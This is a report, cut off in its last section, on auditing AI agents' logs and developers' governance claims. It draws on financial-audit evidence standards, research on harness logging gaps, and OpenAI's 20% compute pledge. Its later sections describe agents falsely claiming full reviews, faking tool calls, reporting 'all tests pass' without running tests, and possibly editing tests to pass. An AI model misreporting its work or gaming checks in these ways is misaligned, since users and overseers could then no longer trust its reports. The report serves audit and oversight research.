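# Auditing AI records and governance claims without trusting the developer

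## What it means to check a claim without trusting the party that made it

In this report, the *builder* is the company or other party that develops or operates an AI system and makes claims about it, for example that an agent completed a task or that a person approves every payment the agent sends. The builder usually also holds the evidence for these claims. An audit of AI records tests them from outside, with methods that come largely from financial auditing and computer security.

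Suppose a client uses a builder's coding agent to fix a bug in an invoicing program that has 212 automated tests. The agent edits the code and reports "all tests passed". The builder's log also records that a test run finished at 14:02 with all 212 tests passing. But the client keeps a separate test server that neither the builder nor the agent can write to. At 14:20, that server fetches the delivered code, runs its own copy of the 212 tests and records one failure.

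The agent's closing message is a *self-report*, a statement in which an AI system describes its own actions, reasons or beliefs. The log entry is the builder's record. The server's result is an *independent record*, which the audited party does not write and cannot alter. The self-report and the builder's record agree, but this adds little evidence because the agent got its test result from the same software that wrote the log. A fault in that software would affect both.

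Nothing so far shows that anyone lied. The agent may have run the tests at 14:02 and then made one more edit. It may have changed a test in its own copy so that the code would pass. The failing test may also depend on the clock or the network and fail one time in fifty. So the auditor has to confirm that the log and the server refer to the same version of the code, compare the two copies of the tests, and rerun the failing test several times. If the test still fails after these checks, the claim is false for the delivered code, even if the 14:02 entry was accurate. Part of the problem is that "all tests passed" doesn't specify a version or a time. An *auditable claim* specifies its policy, its scope, the required records and who writes each one, and a decision rule, all before anyone reads a record.

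### Agents, harnesses and transcripts

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the international standard definition of an AI agent as an automated system that takes in information about its surroundings, reacts to them and pursues goals through its actions. Current coding agents combine a language model with ordinary software. The model only produces text, some of which requests an action, such as running the tests. Engineers call these requests tool calls. The *harness*, the software that runs the model as an agent, carries out the request, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. The harness usually writes the log as well.

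The *transcript* is the stored sequence of the model's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one run. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent can write in the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For coding agents, testers usually check the outcome by running the test suite, as the client's server does in the invented case.

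Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of a run, but an auditor of a deployed system has to establish that the record is complete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the records of five harnesses with a log they kept outside the harness. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model to send one call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one vendor's model. Every line in the record of the three-call run was true, and none of them suggested that anything was missing.

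Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 records were misleading, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. But an auditor who holds a single record cannot tell from it whether it is misleading. Other frameworks don't solve this problem, because in all sixteen that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness writes the record.

### Integrity is not completeness

People who build logging systems often use cryptography to answer doubts about a log. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and a sound hash function makes it impractical to construct a second file that matches. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see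 the mismatch. However, the writer of the log can alter entry 40 and then recompute every later hash. The chain therefore reveals changes by its own writer only when an outside party already holds one of the original hashes, called an *anchor*.

A *digital signature* lets anyone check that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly these data. The signer uses the private key to compute the signature from the data, and publishes a matching public key that others use to check it. As long as the private key stays secret and the algorithm is secure, nobody else can produce that signature, but the signer can still sign false data.

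Hashes and signatures protect *integrity*, which means that a record has not changed since it was written. *Completeness* means that the record holds every relevant event. Dai and colleagues tested integrity protection alone by having a harness called aider keep a hash chain over its own log, then making it write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence that the model never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computes its hashes over whatever it writes. The inserted sentences also show that a log can be intact and complete but still untrue.

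An independent record can prove that an event took place without establishing who caused it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a teaching example in which a firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Checking the log's signatures does not reveal the fourth email, and the gateway record does not establish why the log omits it. The agent may have sent it outside the logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper leaves that email undecided until another record identifies the sender.

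Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them and the harness works correctly. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification services that monitored 3,413 public addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read them only in part. For 74 of these, reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the tool's limit. The hash of a cut-off page is a correct hash, and a signature over it will verify, but it is evidence only about the first eight megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every record used to support a conclusion include a note of whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the observer left out and why.

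### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long had the same difficulty, because the company under audit keeps the books. Two standards set out how they weigh evidence. One is International Standard on Auditing 500, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and reproduced in the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). The US counterpart is *AS 1105*, from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies. Both standards concern financial statements, and neither binds an AI auditor. Both present their rankings of evidence as generalisations, which the facts of a case can overturn. The IAASB is revising the international standard. Its draft, open for comment until 15 December 2026, strengthens the requirements for judging relevance and reliability (IAASB, 2026), and it aims to issue the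 final standard in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company ranks above evidence from inside it. The company gains from a favourable result and controls its own ledgers, whereas a bank that confirms a balance keeps its books for its own purposes. For an AI system, the outside source can be a cloud provider that bills for computing time, a mail gateway that the developer doesn't control, or the client's test server. The source must also know what happened. A user who complains that an agent "deleted everything" is independent of the developer but may have no idea what the agent did.

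How outside evidence reaches the auditor also matters. A newer paragraph of the US standard covers electronic information that a company received from others and then passed to its auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. This requirement applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, *Release No. 2025-004*, 2025). The rule also applies easily to AI audits. If a builder downloads a cloud provider's usage log, filters it and emails the spreadsheet, the auditor should treat the spreadsheet as the builder's own record until the provider confirms it.

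A company's internal records are still evidence, and they are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. The PCAOB has auditors test either the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information or the controls over both. For a developer's log, that means asking who can write to it or delete from it, including the AI agent, which may have permission to edit files on the machine that stores the log.

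Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get secondhand, because each intermediary can make a mistake or choose what to pass on. Running the 212 tests gives an auditor better evidence than reading that somebody ran them. Observation is also direct, but IAASA notes that it covers only the moment when it takes place and that people may work differently when watched. If a builder stages a demonstration in which the agent waits for approval before sending an email, the auditor still needs separate evidence of whether it waited before sending last March's emails.

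Original documents are better evidence than copies because somebody can alter or crop a page while copying it. A digital copy, however, can match the original bit for bit. An auditor can accept a copy of a log as equal to the original if its hash matches one that an outside party received when the log was new. Converting a log into a screenshot, dashboard chart or summary is riskier than copying it, because someone selects what to show, and the reliability of the result depends on who controlled that selection.

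The international standard also ranks a written record made at the time above a later spoken account. People forget, and once they know a dispute has begun, they have reasons to remember selectively. For an agent, the log entry made when the tests ran corresponds to the record made at the time, while the closing summary, though written, corresponds to the later account.

Under both standards, an auditor cannot rely on questioning staff alone. Employees may be mistaken, may know only their own part of the work, or may have an interest in the answer. According to the international text, an inquiry can turn up evidence of a misstatement but ordinarily cannot establish that there is none. An engineer's admission that the approval step was off for a week gives the auditor a strong lead, but if the engineer insists that it was always on, the auditor still needs the configuration history. The same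 holds when the auditor questions the agent.

IAASA says that obtaining more evidence may not compensate for its poor quality. Ten thousand lines from one harness still come from a single source, whereas agreement between sources of different origin adds assurance. When sources conflict, the auditor has to do further work to resolve the conflict and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. In the invented case, if the log turns out to have recorded a pass that never happened, the client has reason to doubt the builder's other logs as well.

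Financial auditors test separately whether the transactions in a ledger occurred and whether any are missing, because the two tests run in opposite directions. Studying the bills in a company's books won't reveal the bills left out, so an auditor looks for those by starting from later payments and suppliers' statements. For an AI agent, the auditor traces log entries to outside evidence to check that the actions happened, and traces outside records back to the log to check that no actions are missing.

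The comparison with finance is weaker here, because a company's supplier keeps its own books, while an agent's log, as Zhao observes, has no independent counterpart by default. An AI auditor who applies the ranking may find no evidence of the highest-ranked kinds, and nobody can create an independent record of a run after it has ended. The client in the invented case could check the agent's message because the test server already existed and the delivered code could be tested again, but sending an email again would not show whether someone had approved it.

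### What a system did and how a company governs it

An auditor can check claims about what a system did, such as claims about a test run or a payment, against logs, gateway records and test results. Claims about how a company governs a system concern rules, decisions and responsibilities, for example that a safety team can block a release or that only named staff can copy a model. To check these, the auditor reads approvals, minutes, access lists and successive versions of policies, and interviews staff. Independent records are scarcer for governance claims because outsiders rarely keep copies of a company's minutes. Dates therefore matter more, since a policy the company wrote after an incident was not in force when it happened.

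Many claims, such as "A person approves every external email," combine a rule with the assertion that it worked every time. In Zhao's example, the agent's configuration includes an approval step. This establishes how the firm set up the agent, but the configuration doesn't record emails, so it can't show that a person approved each one sent in March.

The idea of building oversight around checkable claims owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies followed them. The paper defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument, and made ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware. These included third-party audits, to address the weak incentives in self-reporting,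 and audit trails that log the steps of a system's design, testing and operation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) developed the recommendation for third-party audits into a proposal for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information about systems, hardware and governance practices. But the 2020 paper also noted that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from the information companies publish, and access alone does not make a vague claim checkable. One of its sample claims was a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to think of a record that would show such a promise to be false.

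## Rewording an assurance so that it can be checked

A builder can make most assurances about an AI agent checkable by narrowing them, although a promise to act in society's interests may be too broad for this to work. Under Zhao's definition, an auditable claim has four parts (a policy, a scope, records and who writes them, and a decision rule). The definition also requires the version of the policy, the period covered, and records that the auditor can obtain. Fixing all this in advance stops either side from picking the rule that suits the evidence. "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it names no policy, period or record.

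The method adapts an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits. Before accepting a job under that standard, a practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. Zhao borrows only the standard's structure. The resulting verdicts concern a stated policy, not whether anyone complied with the law.

A claim that every action in scope met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* when the records establish that at least one authentic action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record where it should appear must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records cover every action in scope and each action conforms. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled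 it.

Other kinds of claims need their own decision rules. For example, a builder might state that an evaluation shows its detector catches agents with more permissions than their tasks need. Zhao reran one such evaluation, CatchBench, which covers 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A five-rule detector scored 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Its score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source. A trivial detector that flags every configuration scored 0.601 overall and narrowly beat the five-rule detector on two sources. So the decision rule for this claim has to require the builder to name the detector's version and report its results on each source next to those of a trivial baseline.

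### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with a constructed case. A firm's agent can read one folder of legal documents, summarise them and send them by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Three systems keep records. The agent keeps its own log. An authorisation server issues *grants*, which are specific permissions, and logs who approved each one. A mail gateway logs every delivery and computes a hash of every attachment.

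Under version 3 of the firm's policy P-7, every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7.

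The reworded claim is much narrower than the firm's sentence. It doesn't cover emails without attachments or other months, and it allows batch approval. Anyone who took the original sentence to mean that a person looks at each email before it goes out can now see, without reading any logs, that P-7 never required that.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. That is enough to answer a question about permissions, because it shows that the agent could email any domain, although its task involved a single outside lawyer. But the configuration lists no emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the March claim is true.

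In state B, three records agree about tx-19, an email of 4 March. The agent's log lists a grant. The server's log records a user called Alvarez approving that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway's log records the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. The server's entry determines that this is state B, because the other two logs can't establish that a person approved the grant in time. So tx-19 met P-7, but the March claim holds only if the records match in the same way for every other delivery.

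State C concerns tx-23, which the agent sent to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation made under Alvarez's account in the agent's own chat window, but the confirmation names no grant. The gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. The server's log is again the deciding evidence, because it contains no grant that covers the email. This one email contradicts the whole March claim if the server's log is complete for the entire period in which someone could have approved a grant, which may begin before March.

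The confirmation in the chat window doesn't help the firm, because P-7 requires a grant from the server. Under a draft internet standard for agent identity that Zhao cites, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict is narrow, though, and Alvarez may well have meant to send the document.

In State D, the agent's log entry for tx-31 also lists no grant, and it lacks the identifier that would link it to entries in the other logs. But the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so it would be a mistake to report a violation. The auditor reports the verdict on this email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

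This gives a builder a reason to lose logs, since a missing log can turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one. Zhao leaves open whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation. A buyer can address this in the contract, for instance by treating more than a set number of undecidable emails as a breach of the duty to keep records. The breach doesn't depend on what the emails contained, so the auditor doesn't have to guess.

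State E is the fourth email from the earlier example, which appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. As in state C, the server holds no grant for it. In state C, however, the agent's own entry established that the agent had sent the email. Here a person may have used the shared account, and the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. A field in the gateway's log identifying the program that submitted the email would show whether the agent sent it, but the firm's gateway didn't keep one. Zhao recommends adding this field. Zhao also recommends having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would have stopped tx-23 from leaving the firm.

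### When two histories leave the same records

Zhao proves under a simple model that some of these gaps remain however skilfully the auditor reads the records. In this model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may leave actions out, but it never logs an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If a signed-in account approves something, the account's holder approved it. A complete record holds every event of its kind in its period. A decision rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

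In one possible month, the agent sends two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log reads the same two entries in both cases. The decision rule uses only what the auditor reads, so it must return the same verdict for both months. "Supported" would be wrong for the month with *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the month without it, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

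The same argument works for any set of records. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, a history with that action fits the evidence as well as one without it, so no sound rule can return "supported". Signatures and anchors on the agent's log don't change this, because they protect only the log's integrity.

Refuting a claim is easier than supporting it, because one proven exception is enough, while support needs evidence about every action in scope. If the records establish that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log has no grant for it, every history that fits these records contains a violation, and no further record can change that. How hard it is to refute a claim also depends on the policy. P-7 requires an approval, so the auditor has to prove that no approval was given, which takes a complete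 log. If the policy had banned emails to journalists, one authentic record of a delivery to a journalist would have been enough.

If one of the model's assumptions is wrong, dropping it only adds possible histories. The pairs of histories that ruled out "supported" remain possible, so those results stand. The result about contradiction is less secure. In state C, the evidence that the agent sent tx-23 comes from the agent's own log, and it counts only if the log contains no invented entries. This assumption can fail, since Dai and colleagues got a harness to write invented sentences into its log, though a builder has little reason to invent an entry that incriminates the builder. The assumption about accounts seems less reliable for agents that work inside a user's browser, which might be able to press the approval button themselves while the user is signed in.

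A reader outside the firm should also check who counts as the audited party. In Zhao's model it is only the agent and its team, so a gateway run by the firm's IT department counts as independent. A client who doesn't trust the firm as a whole can't accept that, because in the example the firm's own staff export both the gateway log and the grant log. For this client, the gateway log is independent only if an outside mail provider operates the gateway and sends the log directly.

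The proofs establish requirements for support but don't guarantee that meeting them is enough. For instance, even a perfect gateway log misses a document that the agent uploads through a web form, so support also requires a gateway that no relevant action can bypass. Zhao has not tested the method on real records, but outlines a test that would plant known violations in a full set of records, delete some fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reach the wrong verdict.

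### Approval of the exact action

An approval also has to identify what the person approved. The effect of an email depends on its arguments, the values that the agent passes to the email tool, such as the recipient and the attachment. Suppose the independent records show that Alvarez approved an email at 15:40 but not which recipient Alvarez approved. In one history, Alvarez approved sending the file to the firm's outside lawyer, and the agent sent it to a journalist instead. In another, Alvarez approved sending it to the journalist. Both fit the records, so by the argument above no sound rule can support the claim.

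The grant in state B closes this gap because it includes both the recipient and the attachment's hash. The gateway hashes the file it delivers, so if the agent had swapped the attachment after approval, the two hashes would differ.

Current logging rules don't always require this much. The draft standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, and according to Zhao these include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A builder could meet that minimum and still leave the auditor with an undecidable claim. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify which records settle a claim.

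Zhao argues that one approval for a defined batch of actions is just as checkable as separate approval of each action, and that constant requests may encourage people to trust the machine and click through. Neither form of approval establishes what the person understood when giving it.

### What a random sample can establish

Zhao sets sampling aside. The email case doesn't need it, because a program can compare every delivery in the gateway's log with the grant log. But checking some policies requires a person to read the emails, for example a rule that the agent must not disclose anything that identifies a client. If the agent sent 20,000 emails, the auditor will probably read a random sample.

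Suppose the auditor reads *n* emails and finds no violation. If a share *p* of all the emails break the rule, the chance that *n* independent random draws contain no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If the auditor reads 300 emails and finds no violation, the bound is about 1%.

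Medical statisticians use the same formula. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The formula gives a one-sided bound, whereas a statistics page from the University of York uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 5% with 2.5% and raises the limit for 300 clean emails to about 1.2%. The auditor should choose between the two before drawing the sample.

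A sample with no violations is weak evidence that none occurred. If one email in 10,000 broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including a violation. A sample can support a claim such as "fewer than 1% of emails disclosed a client's identity", but 1% of 20,000 emails is still 200 violations. To support the claim that no email disclosed a client's identity, the auditor has to check all of them.

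The formula also assumes the auditor has a complete list of emails to sample from. If the sample comes from the agent's log, the bound applies only to the emails the agent logged, and the omitted ones may be the worst. The auditor should sample from the gateway's log instead, and should choose the emails at random rather than let the builder pick them. Sampling whole days is also risky, because if the agent made all its disclosures during one bad week, the auditor would learn very little about that week from 300 emails sent on a few other days.

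The audit needs a separate rule for emails the auditor can't classify. Suppose 299 of 300 sampled emails are clean and the auditor can't open the attachment on the last one. The upper bound is about 1% if that email was fine and about 1.6% if it wasn't. Reporting both figures is more honest than dropping the email from the sample.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Pledges about how a company spends its resources are harder to reword than claims about emails. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to find ways of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of a promise about compute (computing power). In the opening lines, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says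 it is dedicating that 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that it expects many teams to contribute. The first version reads like a budget for the new team alone, while the second describes a budget for work on the problem across teams.

It was also easy to misread what the 20% was a share of. "Secured to date" refers to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a fifth of the compute that the company "has secured over the next four years". If a company's compute grew tenfold between 2023 and 2027, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the 2027 amount.

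OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

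These sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the Senate in written testimony that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Together these accounts are good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence about whether OpenAI kept its pledge, which on one reading gave it until July 2027 and allowed other teams' work to count.

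In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety", what steps it was taking to do so, and, if it would not, what the real percentage was. Their wording left out the original commitment's phrase "secured to date" and broadened alignment to safety. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), the company replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024).

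That is a broader category than the one in the announcement, which described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models. With the broader category, existing safety work could fill part of the 20%. The category has since become easier to fill, because OpenAI's new monitoring is a safety effort, and monitoring can use a lot of compute without being research on how to align superintelligence. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate of the compute overhead. That overhead is a share of something other than the compute of July 2023, so the two 20% figures aren't comparable.

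The table gives one auditable version of the pledge. Other versions would also fit the announcement, and only OpenAI could have said in 2023 which one it meant.

| Element | In the announcement | In an auditable version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 20% of the compute "secured to date" | At least 20% of the chip-hours available over four years from the chips that OpenAI owned or had under contract on 5 July 2023, adjusted for type of chip |
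| Scope | Superintelligence alignment, over four years | Computing jobs from 5 July 2023 to 4 July 2027, for projects that meet a written definition of alignment research; safety work on current products does not count |
| Records and writers | None | Contracts and invoices from chip suppliers and cloud providers; OpenAI's usage log for each project; its quarterly compute budgets and its decisions on requests for extra capacity |
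| Decision rule | None | Supported once verified jobs reach the 20%; contradicted if a complete usage log is below it on 4 July 2027; otherwise undecidable |

This claim sets a minimum for a total, which reverses the asymmetry of the email case. Once the auditor has verified enough alignment jobs to reach 20%, the claim is supported, even if records of other work are missing. To contradict it, the auditor needs a complete account of alignment work across the company, which Fortune's sources could not supply. Even if they were right about the Superalignment team, other teams could have done enough alignment research to make up the difference, or could still do so by July 2027, so the company-wide pledge is undecidable from these accounts.

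A narrower claim, that the team itself received 20% of the 2023 compute in its first year, could have been settled in May 2024. An auditor would have needed the quarterly budgets, the team's requests for extra capacity with management's answers, and the usage log for the team's projects. These are all OpenAI's own records, so the auditor would also have had to compare the usage log's totals with the cloud providers' invoices.

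For the company-wide claim, the auditor also needs to check what the compute was used for. A developer that wants to meet a minimum gains by understating the compute it had in 2023 and by labelling other work as alignment research. Suppliers' contracts and invoices can expose an understated total but not false labels, because a cloud provider usually knows how many chips a customer used without knowing what the work was for. The auditor would have to sample the work that OpenAI counted and read the project files. A few large training runs probably account for most of the compute, so the auditor should sample chip-hours at random rather than jobs. If 300 chip-hours all turn out to be alignment research, then probably no more than about 1% of the hours that OpenAI counted are something else, and the counted total should exceed the 20% by at least that margin.

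## Weighing what an AI system says about its own work

An agent's own account of its work is usually the easiest evidence for an auditor to get. In the invoicing example, it was the message "all tests passed". Such a message can help the auditor decide where to look, but the auditor shouldn't use it to settle whether a claim about the work is true. The exception is a claim about what the agent told its user, because then the message itself is the record.

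### How a self-report arises

A language model generates text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software running the model picks one. At the end of an agent's run, that text includes the user's request, the agent's plan and the results of its tool calls. If one result reads "212 passed", the model will probably write that the tests passed. But nothing in this process forces that sentence to match the log, and the model may write it because the user asked for a test run, because the plan included one, or because messages about finished bug fixes often contain it.

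Training may make false reports more likely. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A grader that can't tell finished work from a convincing claim of finished work will reward both, and it may score an honest "I read half the files" below either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one explanation for the false reports it measured. It also suggests that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, and so never met a case where reporting the work as done would be false. The paper tested neither explanation.

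An auditor may meet self-reports in three forms. The *closing report* is the agent's final message to the user. The *written reasoning*, which engineers call the chain of thought, is text the model generates before it acts or answers. The third form is the model's answers when somebody questions it later. The auditor has to distinguish all three from the tool results in the same transcript. "I have now read the config file" is a self-report even if it appears in the middle of a log, whereas a tool result with the file's contents is a record. Agents can make this distinction harder by faking tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident at OpenAI, where at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked calls.

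### Claims of a full review

OverclaimBench, built by Smyth and colleagues, measures how often agents' closing reports misstate the work. In each of its five tasks, an agent is asked to review a large set of files and write a short brief. One set contains 240 mathematical proofs, and another contains the source code of a payments service. The tested models can take in any of these sets at once, so an agent could have read every file. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to lie.

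Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. A program checked the tool results to see which files each agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the results contained even one line found only in that file. A language model judge then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

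In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Of the reports from these runs, 409 falsely claimed a full review, 213 didn't mention the gap, and 152 admitted it. So 80.4% of these reports were misleading, with a range from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Even if all 366 runs that opened every file claimed a full review, more than half of all such claims (409 of 775) would have been false.

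In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them "in full". An auditor can quickly catch that by checking the transcript. GPT-5.6-terra's statement that the agent had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" is harder to catch because it was true. The agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file doesn't involve reading it. An auditor should therefore check exactly which action each verb in a report describes.

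Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Much of this difference came from the files left unopened. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, perhaps partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. An honest report is therefore not evidence of a thorough review, but the client can tell from an admission that someone still has to read the rest.

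A log of the files an agent opened can refute its claim to have read everything, but it can't establish that the agent checked what it read. When the researchers gave a model just one faulty proof to approve, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the proof line by line.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take over part of the work. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183. A client would be better off with subagents, as long as nobody took the better coverage as a reason to trust the reports.

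The 80.4% isn't a rate for everyday work. The researchers made the tasks large because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. When they had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was right.

### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

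Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Both a closing report and a log were available for 5,115 of the sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

This figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7%, even if one claim covers many actions, such as "I updated all the test files". An auditor who follows up every claim in a closing report will still leave most of the session unexamined, though the result doesn't show that agents concealed anything. A short report isn't a sign of trouble either, because reports were only about 1.6 percentage points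 less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The study also tried to measure how many claims were false, but the measure failed validation. Where simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. The researchers checked 99 of these verdicts by hand. The model was much too lenient, accepting 66 of the claims when the human coder accepted only 36. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the resulting estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. An auditor who uses one model to check another's report needs the same kind of hand check.

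The failed step also affects the one-in-eleven figure a little, because the same model helped match claims to actions. The researchers argue that a lenient judge can only make reports look more complete than they are. That is mostly right, but the judge also rejected seven claims that the human coder accepted, so some of its errors make reports look less complete.

In one hand-checked case, an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched through test files but never run a test. In another, the agent announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), although the log contained no command that would create one. A log can be incomplete, as Dai and colleagues found, so the auditor should look for the pull request itself before calling the report false.

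An agent's plan may be one source of such errors. For 2,327 sessions, the researchers compared the order of actions implied by the report with the order in the plan and in the log. The further the work had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation is built into the comparison, because if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and the report can't score as closer to the plan. An auditor can still use the idea by first checking report sentences that match a planned step but have no matching log entry.

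### Omitted incidents and false denials

A report can also leave out a security problem that the agent noticed. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested this with a trap based on how Python loads code. When a program imports a standard module, Python may search the working folder first and run a file there with the same name. The researchers planted such a file, which wrote a harmless marker to disk and then passed on the real module's functions so the agent could continue its task. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file change.

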